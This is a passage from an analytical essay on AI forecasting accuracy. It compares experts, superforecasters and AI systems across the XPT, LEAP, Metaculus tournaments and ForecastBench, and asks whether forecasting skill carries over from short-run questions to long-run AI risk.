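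A miss in either direction lowers an accuracy score, so errors don't cancel out. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which gives 0 to a forecast that spreads probability evenly and rises as a forecaster puts more probability near the actual answer. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of the tournament forecasts scored below 0. The comparison is a little unfair to the tournament because many of its questions closed a year or more before the answer was known, while people can often keep updating their forecasts on an ordinary Metaculus question until the answer is nearly obvious.

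However, Prieto found no sign that forecasts were worse when the wait between closing and resolution was longer, so the timing may not explain much of the gap. Questions with more forecasters did not score better either, though all had at least 25, and adding people to a crowd of that size may not help much. A smaller Metaculus tournament in 2019 and 2020, with some of the site's best forecasters and specialists in AI safety, averaged 1.766 on 11 numeric questions. That is much closer to the site's average, but the questions were different, so the better score may not reflect better forecasters.

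These results suggest that questions about AI trends are not easy to forecast. Nearly all of the tournament's questions had past data to extrapolate from, but forecasters still did worse on them than on the site's other numeric questions.

### What the supercomputer questions measured

Some of the measures had little to do with AI. This weakens an appealing explanation that Prieto considered for the pattern, which is that AI improves surprisingly quickly on well-defined tests while its resources, attention and economic effects lag behind.

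The TOP500 list ranks the world's most powerful supercomputers. Laboratories mostly use these machines for numerical simulations, and when Prieto wrote, some of the highest-ranked had no graphics processors, the chips that developers rely on to train AI. A technology company could build an enormous AI cluster without affecting the list. Forecasters who overestimated growth in the TOP500 therefore did not necessarily overestimate growth in AI training. The XPT's participants, who forecast spending on training directly, greatly underestimated it. Counts of preprints over six months have a similar weakness, since they may depend more on the dates of conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing.

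The direction of the errors has also changed since Prieto's tournament. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in the AI Digest survey at the end of 2024 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Prieto's forecasters had been too low on benchmarks and, if anything, too high on economic indicators. A fixed correction for each subject, based on the older tournament, would therefore have made the newer revenue forecasts worse. Most of the tournament's questions came due before ChatGPT was released or soon afterwards, when AI capabilities and funding were growing from a much smaller base.

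### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Metaculus now claims in *Less Noise, More Truth* that events to which its Community Prediction gives a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time. This claim covers every subject on the site, so it could be true even if forecasts about AI were consistently too high or too low.

*The knowability of the future*, a much larger study, examined about a million resolved forecasts on four platforms and in twelve subject areas. Here too, probabilities closely matched the frequency of outcomes overall, but EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasters systematically overestimated or underestimated outcomes in some highly consequential areas.

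Metaculus's recent tournaments include AI questions, but their main results combine these with questions on every other subject. The spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions, 56% of them yes-or-no and 31% numeric. Its AI questions included whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May (it was) and whether OpenAI would file to go public before mid-March. These events were a few months away, unlike the multi-year trends in Prieto's tournament.

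The tournaments are meant to compare AI forecasting systems with people. In the summer round, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) treats as no clear difference. The scores measure each forecaster against others on the same question. This makes the ranking fairer, because nobody gains by choosing easy questions, but the scores don't show which questions were easy, because the average is zero on every question, whether it concerns a benchmark or a court case.

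Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives a newer breakdown by subject, though with a category for technology rather than AI. Across the study's 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, which resolved between 2019 and 2025, the community's Brier score was 0.084. The much worse score of 0.207 for AI questions in 2023 is hard to compare with this one, because Metaculus averaged its scores over each question's whole life, while Spiro seems to have used one forecast per question, probably a late one.

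On 16 technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the community's probabilities were on average 25 percentage points too high. This fits Dillon's finding that the crowd expected too many AI developments to happen on time. On eight technology questions that resolved afterwards, the probabilities were 8 points too low. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned to correct for excessive optimism about technology, that the mix of questions may have changed, or that the difference may be noise.

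The earlier figure is more robust than the later one, because four of the 16 outcomes would have to change from "no" to "yes" to remove the bias. Among the eight later questions, changing one "yes" to "no" would move the average from 8 points too low to 4 points too high.

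## Whether the groups agree more on trends than on events

The claim that forecasters agree on AI trends but disagree on AI risk goes back to the XPT. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed significantly more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risks. The institute planned a separate post on the near-term outcomes but dropped it.

A reader's comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes a similar finding from the full XPT report, that the participants most and least concerned about AI risk agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. This suggests that views about the next few years had little effect on who worried about extinction. But the two groups were defined by their concern about AI, so they were bound to differ widely on AI risk. They would probably differ less on other questions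 even if participants overall disagreed just as much about those. Comparing experts with superforecasters avoids this problem.

### The gaps in percentage points and in odds

The simplest way to measure the gap between two forecasts is to subtract one probability from the other. Experts gave a 25% chance to the score that models reached on MMLU and superforecasters gave it 7.2%, a gap of about 18 percentage points.

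Another way is to compare odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For MMLU, the experts' odds were 0.25/0.75, or 0.333, and the superforecasters' were 0.072/0.928, or 0.078. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.3.

The advantage of comparing odds rather than probabilities is that the ratio stays the same when the question is reversed. The experts' 25% is 3.5 times the superforecasters' 7.2%, but if the question had been whether models would fall short of that score, the answers would have been 75% and 92.8%, which look close. The odds differ by a factor of 4.3 either way.

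The table applies both measures to forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar.

| Question | Gap in percentage points | Experts' odds as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 12 | 2.7 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 18 | 4.3 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 23 | 3.1 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 6 | 4.0 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
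| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3 | 35 |

The common claim that the groups agree more on trends than on events holds if disagreement is measured in odds, since the groups were further apart on every risk question than on any benchmark. But in percentage points, they were further apart on all three benchmarks than on any of the risk questions, which contradicts the claim.

The institute's researchers have measured the groups' disagreement in both percentage points and ratios. In their announcement, they used percentage points to rank AI as the risk on which the groups differed most. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger instead used ratios to compare forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from all causes. Experts gave extinction a 6% chance and superforecasters 1%, a factor of six. Experts gave catastrophe a 20% chance and superforecasters 9%, a factor of about two, so Karger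 called those forecasts "maybe more similar". In percentage points, though, the catastrophe forecasts were further apart, by 11 points against 5 for extinction.

### Which scale suits which decision

Differences in accuracy scores depend mainly on how many percentage points separate the forecasts. If the experts' probability were exactly right, the superforecasters' expected Brier score would be worse than the experts' by the square of the difference between the two probabilities. That is 0.055 for QuALITY but only 0.0007 for extinction by 2100, so the two extinction forecasts would have almost the same expected scores.

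The ratio between the two groups' forecasts matters more for spending on prevention. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk of extinction by AI would lower that risk by 0.3 percentage points if the experts are right and by 0.038 if the superforecasters are. A funder who pays a fixed amount per percentage point would pay about eight times as much in the first case.

Odds are the best of these scales for judging how differently the groups see the world, because under Bayes' rule new evidence multiplies a person's odds. The ratio between two people's odds therefore measures how strong the evidence would have to be to move one to the other's forecast. Moving from the superforecasters' forecast of extinction to the experts' would take evidence about eight times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. For the MATH score, a ratio of less than three would be enough.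 Measured in odds, the common claim that the groups agree more on trends than on events holds for these questions.

A large ratio may make no difference to a decision. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether faster science is worth the added danger. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly mortality risk 18 times as high as the superforecasters' do, but even the higher figure is too low to change the answer much. For extinction, the ratio is 143, and the choice of group could plausibly change the answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high" and should therefore lead to the same policies.

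### Why the comparison is uneven

The benchmark and catastrophe probabilities come from different procedures. For benchmarks, participants forecast a range of possible scores, and the institute used those forecasts to calculate the probability of the actual result once it was known. For catastrophe, participants directly estimated the chance of a fixed outcome, and the figures are group medians.

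The size of the gap between the groups on a benchmark depends on where the result falls. Suppose their forecasts for MATH were bell curves of equal width, about half a standard deviation apart. If models had reached the superforecasters' median score, superforecasters would have given that score or better a 50% chance and experts 70%, a gap of 20 points. If models had instead reached a score that superforecasters gave only a 1% chance, experts would have given it 3.6%. The same forecasts would then show a gap of 2.6 points, as small as the one on extinction.

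The time horizons also differ by decades.

### Time horizon, rarity or kind of question

Measured in odds, experts and superforecasters disagreed less about AI catastrophe for later dates than for earlier ones. If long horizons caused the disagreement, they should have disagreed more. The gap also narrows in forecasts of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar's figures give odds ratios between the groups of 9.8 for 2030, 3.3 for 2050 and 2.3 for 2100.

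But an event also becomes more likely as the deadline moves back, so these forecasts can't separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of the event being less rare. Rarity alone could produce much of the pattern. The table shows what experts would have answered, given the superforecasters' forecasts, under two assumptions. The first is that every question asks whether some underlying quantity, such as how capable or dangerous AI becomes, will pass a threshold. The second is that both groups' beliefs follow bell curves of equal width, with the experts' curve always 0.8 standard deviations higher.

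| Question | Superforecasters | Experts, predicted | Experts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 30% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 48% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 12% | 8.6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 11% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.35% |

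Although the figure of 0.8 was chosen to fit, it is striking that a disagreement of constant size comes close to matching both the 18-point gap on MMLU and the 2.6-point gap on extinction. The remaining errors give slight support to the common claim that the groups agree more on trends than on events, since experts were closer to superforecasters than predicted on three of the four progress questions and further away on catastrophe.

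But the result depends on the shape of the curve. With a logistic curve, which looks similar but has thicker tails, a constant shift gives the same odds ratio for common and rare events. Rarity would then explain none of the rise in the odds ratio from around 3 or 4 to 6 or 8. Nobody knows which shape better describes people's beliefs about extinction.

A more direct check is to compare different kinds of question to which superforecasters gave similar probabilities. They gave about a 20% chance both to the QuALITY score and to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. AI experts gave 43.5% and 46%, so the gaps were almost identical, although the first question was about a benchmark and the second about a philosopher's judgment 28 years away. Superforecasters also gave roughly a 2% chance both to the Olympiad result and to an AI catastrophe by 2100, while experts gave 8.6% and 12%. The odds ratio was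 higher for catastrophe, at 6.3 against 4.0, but this difference is much smaller than the full range of odds ratios in the XPT.

These matches are fragile because only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question. Including experts from other fields cuts the odds ratio for 2030 from 9.8 to about 3.

In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's odds of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 200 times the sceptics', but their odds of severe harm over a thousand years were only 1.6 times as high. The collaboration is often cited as evidence that disagreement about AI risk is mostly about timing, but the longer question also covered milder outcomes, such as very low well-being. Another question kept the 2100 deadline but asked about a broader outcome, more than 60% of humans dying within five years. The odds ratio was about 47, so broadening the outcome narrowed the gap considerably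 even with the same deadline. This is only a rough test, because that question may also count deaths that AI didn't cause.

LEAP offers evidence about events that forecasters don't consider rare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of a modest AI disaster by 2050 are close in both odds and percentage points. The groups' medians were the same for when a government would restrict a model's release and nearly identical for the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030.

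Some of LEAP's largest gaps between experts and superforecasters are on trend-like questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. How large this gap looks depends on the scale, because the share was only 0.27% in late 2024. Both groups therefore expected it to multiply, by about 74 times for the median expert and 30 times for the median superforecaster.

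Across LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of cases, lower in 26% and higher in 4%. With only 60 superforecasters, moderate differences could easily go undetected. Still, the groups don't simply agree on trends and differ on events, or the reverse.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation either, because biosecurity specialists and skilled generalists both put the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic at around 0.3%. Past outbreaks and laboratory accidents may have given them a common starting point, which they lack for extinction by AI.

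To separate the explanations, researchers would need questions that differ in only one respect. For example, they could choose a benchmark score and an unprecedented event, each with a 1% chance by 2030 according to superforecasters. If experts gave 3% to the score and 10% to the event, the kind of question would matter even with the horizon and rarity held equal. Repeating both questions for 2050, with criteria changed so that superforecasters still give 1%, would then show the effect of the horizon.

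### Disagreement within groups

Murphy and colleagues combined LEAP experts' forecasts on each question and split the total variation into two parts. Experts' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for 49%, and differences between experts for 51%. About half the variation would therefore remain even if every expert had the same central forecast.

On some questions, experts differ more among themselves than their median differs from the superforecasters' median. One LEAP question asks what share of sales from newly approved US drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The experts' median was 25% and the superforecasters' was 45%. But a quarter of the experts expected at least 50%, and another quarter expected 10% or less.

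Professional background explains little of this disagreement. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on LEAP's early questions. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance alone.

Measures of spread are also hard to interpret when most forecasts are close to zero. For AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, but the standard deviation of their forecasts was 2.6 percentage points. One superforecaster had initially answered 21.9%. That forecast alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.3 points in a group of 88 people who otherwise answered close to zero. One of the institute's analysts acknowledged in a comment that the measure was "a little misleading" here. Odds ratios don't fix this, because the lowest forecast was exactly zero and comparing the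 others with it would mean dividing by zero.

### Changes over time

Agreement within a group can grow without bringing it closer to another group. Discussion during the XPT narrowed the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI by 38%, while the spread among the nine AI experts who gave a date rose by 35%. The two groups' final medians were 14 years apart. If the medians had been equally far apart at the start, the gap would have grown by about 60% relative to the superforecasters' spread, leaving a typical superforecaster more clearly separated from the experts' median.

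Groups can also converge on a worse answer, as they did on AI spending when experts lowered forecasts that were already too low.

The groups converged more clearly on LEAP's repeated question about AI's importance in 2040. The gap between their averages narrowed, and the Forecasting Research Institute also reports changes in which level each person considered most likely. Among experts who answered both times, the share choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. By spring 2026, superforecasters' most common choice had risen from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", which 43% of them chose.

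By then the two groups gave nearly the same average probabilities at every high level. For a change comparable to the rise of humans, experts averaged 11% and superforecasters 8.5%. The public's average barely moved over the same nine months, so the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64 levels.

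## Whether forecasting skill carries over between kinds of question

When experts and superforecasters disagree about a risk that nobody can check for decades, one way to choose between them is to compare their track records. Those records mostly cover short-run questions about things like benchmarks, prices and elections, so they are useful only if skill on such questions carries over to long-run risks.

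Three claims about whether forecasting skill carries over are easy to confuse. The first is that a person who is accurate on one kind of question will also be accurate on another. The second is that if one group beats another on one kind of question, as experts might beat superforecasters, it will also do so on another kind. The third is that accuracy on short-run questions shows whose estimates of long-run risk to believe.

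A group's forecasting advantage can carry over from one kind of question to another even when an individual's does not. Suppose AI experts forecast both benchmark results and AI laws better than superforecasters because they read more about AI, but differences in accuracy among the experts are due to luck. An expert who beat the other experts on benchmarks would then be no more likely than they are to do well on laws.

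The claim about trust is the most demanding because it requires forecasting skill to last over decades and accurate people to give different risk estimates from inaccurate ones. If both groups gave the same estimates, knowing who is accurate wouldn't help anyone choose an estimate.

### Scores on the XPT's 38 resolved questions

The XPT's 38 resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found a statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

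Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the most accurate group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, and the largest gap between groups was less than a fifth of that.

Experts and superforecasters tied overall in accuracy, but which group did better depended on the subject. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the rapid AI progress that occurred. Superforecasters came closer on climate technology, including the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

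Experts expected both AI and climate technology to improve faster than superforecasters did. They were right about AI but wrong about carbon capture and hydrogen. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology, or about their own fields, which would not help them where progress is slow. The comparison covers only a handful of outcomes, and different specialists may have answered the two sets of questions. Still, experts did better than superforecasters on AI trends and worse on climate trends, so their advantage didn't carry over even between two sets of trend questions.

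Two simple rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual participants. The participants' median forecasts did not clearly beat the trend rule, and the evidence that they beat the no-change rule was weak. According to the institute, this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

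The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose faster than either group expected. It ranked well only because of the mix of questions, and a person could rank well for the same reason. Someone who habitually expects little change would look skilled on questions about nuclear weapons but unskilled on questions about language models.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

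The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on the short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The short-run results therefore give no reason to prefer the AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction by AI to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse.

The test compared forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions with their beliefs about long-run ones. It can't show whether short-run skill carries over to long-run questions, because nobody can measure long-run accuracy yet.

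Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1%. Two people with poor short-run records answer 0.1% and 10%, and two people with good records answer 0.5% and 2%. Skill has carried over, since the second pair are closer to the truth. But in each pair, one estimate is too low and the other too high by the same factor, so short-run accuracy has no correlation with whether someone's estimate is high or low.

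In this example, the people with good records agree more closely with each other. A better test of transfer might therefore be whether the XPT's most accurate participants gave less scattered estimates than the rest. That test would still be inconclusive, because accurate people can share a mistake.

The measure of accuracy is also noisy. Suppose the true correlation between short-run skill and risk estimates were 0.3, and only a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from skill and the rest from luck. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates would be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a test would miss a real relationship of this size about half the time. XPT participants were also a select group of mostly good forecasters, and the effects of skill are hard to detect among people who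 differ little in it.

Combining subjects may also have hidden a relationship between accuracy and estimates of extinction risk. People who give low probabilities score best on questions about unlikely events that did not happen, and they may well give low estimates of extinction. But the best scores on the AI questions went to people who expected rapid progress, who may well give high estimates. These tendencies could cancel out in an overall score.

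The near-zero correlations weaken one argument for the lower risk estimates. Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to think extinction unlikely. If that tendency reflected general forecasting skill, participants who best predicted real outcomes would probably have shown it too, but they didn't.

### How many outcomes would separate 3% from 0.38%

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 3% chance, another gives it 0.38%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.03² and 0.0038², which differ by about 0.0009. On an ordinary question, if they give 60% and 70% to an event that does happen, their scores differ by 0.07, nearly 80 times as much.

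Enough questions about rare events would show which of the two forecasters is more accurate. Each outcome shifts the odds on which one is right by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. An event that doesn't happen shifts the odds towards the lower forecast by a factor of 1.027 (0.9962/0.97), and one that does happen shifts them towards the higher forecast by a factor of 7.9 (0.03/0.0038).

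Statisticians add the logarithms of these factors to find how quickly evidence builds up. If 3% is the right probability, the average gain per question is 0.03 × ln(7.9) − 0.97 × ln(1.027), or about 0.036. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln(20), or 3.0, which takes about 83 questions. If 0.38% is right, the average gain is about 0.019, so the same evidence takes about 160 questions.

The next table applies this calculation to four disagreements from the XPT and the later adversarial collaboration. For each disagreement, it shows roughly how many independent questions with the same pair of answers would be needed to reach 20-to-1 evidence.

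| Disagreement | Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Questions if higher is right | Questions if lower is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 83 | 160 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 330 | 980 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 9% | 1% | 25 | 49 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (adversarial collaboration) | 20% | 0.12% | 4 | 14 |

Wide disagreements are much easier to settle than narrow ones if at least one side thinks the event fairly likely. The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration would need only a few suitable questions to settle theirs.

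One event that happens also changes the evidence much more than one that doesn't. If none of 113 events happened, the evidence would favour a probability of 0.38% per event over 3% by 20 to 1. If one of them happened, it would favour 0.38% by only about 2.5 to 1.

No one has 80 or 160 independent questions about human extinction. Forecasters could use other unlikely events, such as smaller disasters, but they would then have to assume that good judgment about those carries over to extinction. Before the XPT began, Karger and colleagues similarly warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find.

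The next XPT outcomes are due in 2030. If AI has caused no catastrophe by then, the odds will move towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. The question of whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists will be more informative, because the odds will move towards the AI experts by a factor of 9 if he does and towards the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.09 if he doesn't. The institute also plans to compare people's accuracy over five to eight years with their views on existential risk. This would lengthen the record of accuracy, but would still compare it only with what people believe about risk.

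### Geopolitical forecasting over months and decades

The Good Judgment Project, which identified the superforecasters, provides the best-known evidence that some people forecast consistently well. It ranked people on more than 100 questions a season, enough to reduce the role of luck. People probably needed some skill at forecasting both events and quantities to reach the top, but an overall ranking can't show whether the best forecasters of elections were also the best forecasters of the price of gold.

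Shorter contests give less stable rankings. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, looked at the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about 50 questions open to people and AI systems. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. If rankings change this much when the kind of question stays the same, a change in rankings between kinds of question is weak evidence that skill hasn't carried over.

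Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, cite research in which selecting superforecasters improved accuracy on short-range questions by 25–40% and training improved it by 8–12%. *How feasible is long range forecasting?* suggests that the project's results are compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling "fairly slowly" on longer-range questions, though nobody can know. A reader replied that there is no general answer to how quickly accuracy falls, because some things, such as whether the Sun will exist in ten years, are easy to predict, while others, such as a coin toss, are impossible.

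Tetlock and colleagues' own long-range forecasting data from 1988 and 1997, described earlier, support the view that whether skill carries over depends on the subject. Specialists and well-educated generalists estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers. In 1997 they also estimated the chance of border changes and successful secessions. These were event-like questions, but about slow-moving subjects whose causes researchers partly understood. The table gives average Brier scores.

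| Subject | Specialists in the subject | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

In this test of the claim about groups, expertise helped on only one of the two subjects, nuclear proliferation. When the nuclear specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for everyone else. Their success therefore did not come simply from predicting proliferation more often.

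Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a nuclear bomb is better defined than the political science of borders. One participant reasoned in 1997 that many countries could build a bomb but strong forces deterred most of them, and that South Asia and North Korea were the places to worry about. Judging by the forecasts, specialists shared this view and others didn't. If Tetlock and colleagues are right, AI experts should have their largest advantage on questions where technical knowledge rules out many outcomes, such as what the next models will be able to do, and a smaller advantage on how governments will respond.

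In the study, the nuclear specialists were already ahead on the five-year forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.02 against 0.03, and they stayed ahead over 25 years. This comes closest to showing that an early lead lasts for decades. However, the forecasts were cumulative, so the later lead partly reflects the same outcomes as the earlier one. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998, for example, counted as an outcome for the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1997.

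The samples were also small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and participants spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the study can't show who could tell a 1% risk from a 5% one.

The 1997 participants also forecast the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is more like forecasting extinction.

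| Nuclear weapon used within | Proliferation specialists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better record. But that record doesn't help in choosing an estimate for 2097, because the two groups gave almost the same one. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters gave very different risk estimates, but their short-run records were too similar to help in choosing between them.

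The specialists' better record on nuclear war should also be interpreted cautiously, because no war broke out in the first ten years and so anyone who gave a low probability scored well. If one had, the specialists would have looked like the worse forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for everyone else (lower is better).

For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score instead, which is −ln(p) when an event with forecast probability p happens. If two forecasts gave an event probabilities of 3% and 0.38% and it happened, their Brier scores would be almost equally bad, at 0.94 and 0.99, while their logarithmic scores would be 3.5 and 5.6 (lower is better for both). The logarithmic score gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a disaster, but judging their accuracy still requires many outcomes.

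Another approach is to look for signs of good judgment that don't depend on outcomes, such as whether a person's forecasts are consistent with one another. If a risk is 1% a year and each year is independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People often underestimate how quickly such risks add up. The nuclear specialists' forecasts seemed to follow this formula somewhat more closely than other people's, though the difference was not statistically significant.

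*How generalizable is good judgment?* reviews earlier research on whether different signs of good judgment go together. In one study of experienced golfers, a task very different from forecasting AI, putting accuracy was strongly correlated with a combined measure of consistency and the ability to tell different cases apart. Consistency checks may expose careless AI forecasts, but two forecasters can each be perfectly consistent even if one puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the other at 20%.

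### Data and market questions on ForecastBench

ForecastBench comes closest to scoring the same forecasters on trends and events. Karger, Bastani and colleagues created it to measure how well AI systems forecast. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, including Metaculus and Polymarket, and often concern one-off events.

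AI systems answer new questions every two weeks, while superforecasters have answered only one round, in July 2024. The benchmark therefore statistically adjusts scores for question difficulty to make them comparable. It reports results on a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the adjusted Brier score. Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50.

AI systems caught up on data questions first. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that scores only data questions, though by mid-April only one still did. At that point superforecasters still led the main leaderboard on both kinds of question. Their lead on market questions was large, at 80.3 to 75.8, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters.

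*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on data questions in May. By July, a system from Cassi AI had become the first named system to rank above them on market questions, and one anonymous entry also did. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

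The institute tested whether the top systems' overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is strong evidence of a difference, but they don't prove that accuracy was equal either. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

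These results suggest that a group's lead on one kind of question doesn't immediately become a lead on the other. AI systems equalled superforecasters on data questions while still behind on market questions, then caught up on market questions within a couple of months. The institute had expected data questions to be easier for them, because those questions depend heavily on looking up figures and working out base rates. The numbers of entries above superforecasters, 17 on data questions and two on market questions, aren't directly comparable, because new entries appear on the main leaderboard only after 50 days.

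An older study has better evidence about individual AI models. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, scored 12 models on Metaculus questions from 2024. More than 80 were on economics, including inflation and unemployment figures, and more than 80 were on politics, including the dates of election debates. The top three models in both subjects were o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two subjects was about 0.64.

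This moderately supports the claim about individuals, at least for AI. The exception was o3-pro, which ranked fifth on politics and last on economics. Both subjects included a mix of trend and event questions. These models also differed in ability far more than the XPT's participants did, which makes a correlation easier to find.

### The market price in the question

Market questions are an imperfect test of judgment about events because every forecaster on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, human or AI, could see the crowd's forecast from ten days before answers were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that someone who repeated that forecast would score 70.9 on the Brier Index in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi AI's system.

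Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been given. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry demonstrably beat that price. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest to doing so. On the 57 market questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market on the day forecasts were due.

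ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. On market questions, they scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, still worse than copying the price. Most of their apparent skill at forecasting events therefore came from the crowd's forecasts. More advanced systems can search the web, and some may find current prices themselves. A system could rank highly on both kinds of question without one skill carrying over, by extrapolating data on one kind and adjusting other people's forecasts on the other.

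Dominus also found that the published scores are not comparable over time. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The scale depends on the difficulty of all the market questions, which had become harder. The superforecasters' margin over the market price, before conversion to the index, stayed the same.

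### Good Judgment's objections

A week after the institute announced parity between AI and superforecasters, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison used two-year-old human forecasts, while the AI systems kept improving. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, but these had worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment estimated that about eight of them answered each question, compared with at least 16 on even its most basic paid projects.

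These are good reasons not to treat the ForecastBench score as the best people can do. They matter less for the narrower question of whether AI now forecasts as well as superforecasters working alone. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also argues that many market questions are in effect data questions. Its examples include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. If both halves of the benchmark contain questions that people can answer from records, similar rankings on the two halves are weaker evidence that skill at extrapolating trends carries over to events.

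Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* comparison of AI, markets and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions as an alternative test. The AI system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s and the AI system at times put it below 90%. The cut happened, but the difference between forecasts of 100% and 92% on one question is about 0.006 in Brier score. A comparison would need to cover many decisions to show that the superforecasters had better judgment.

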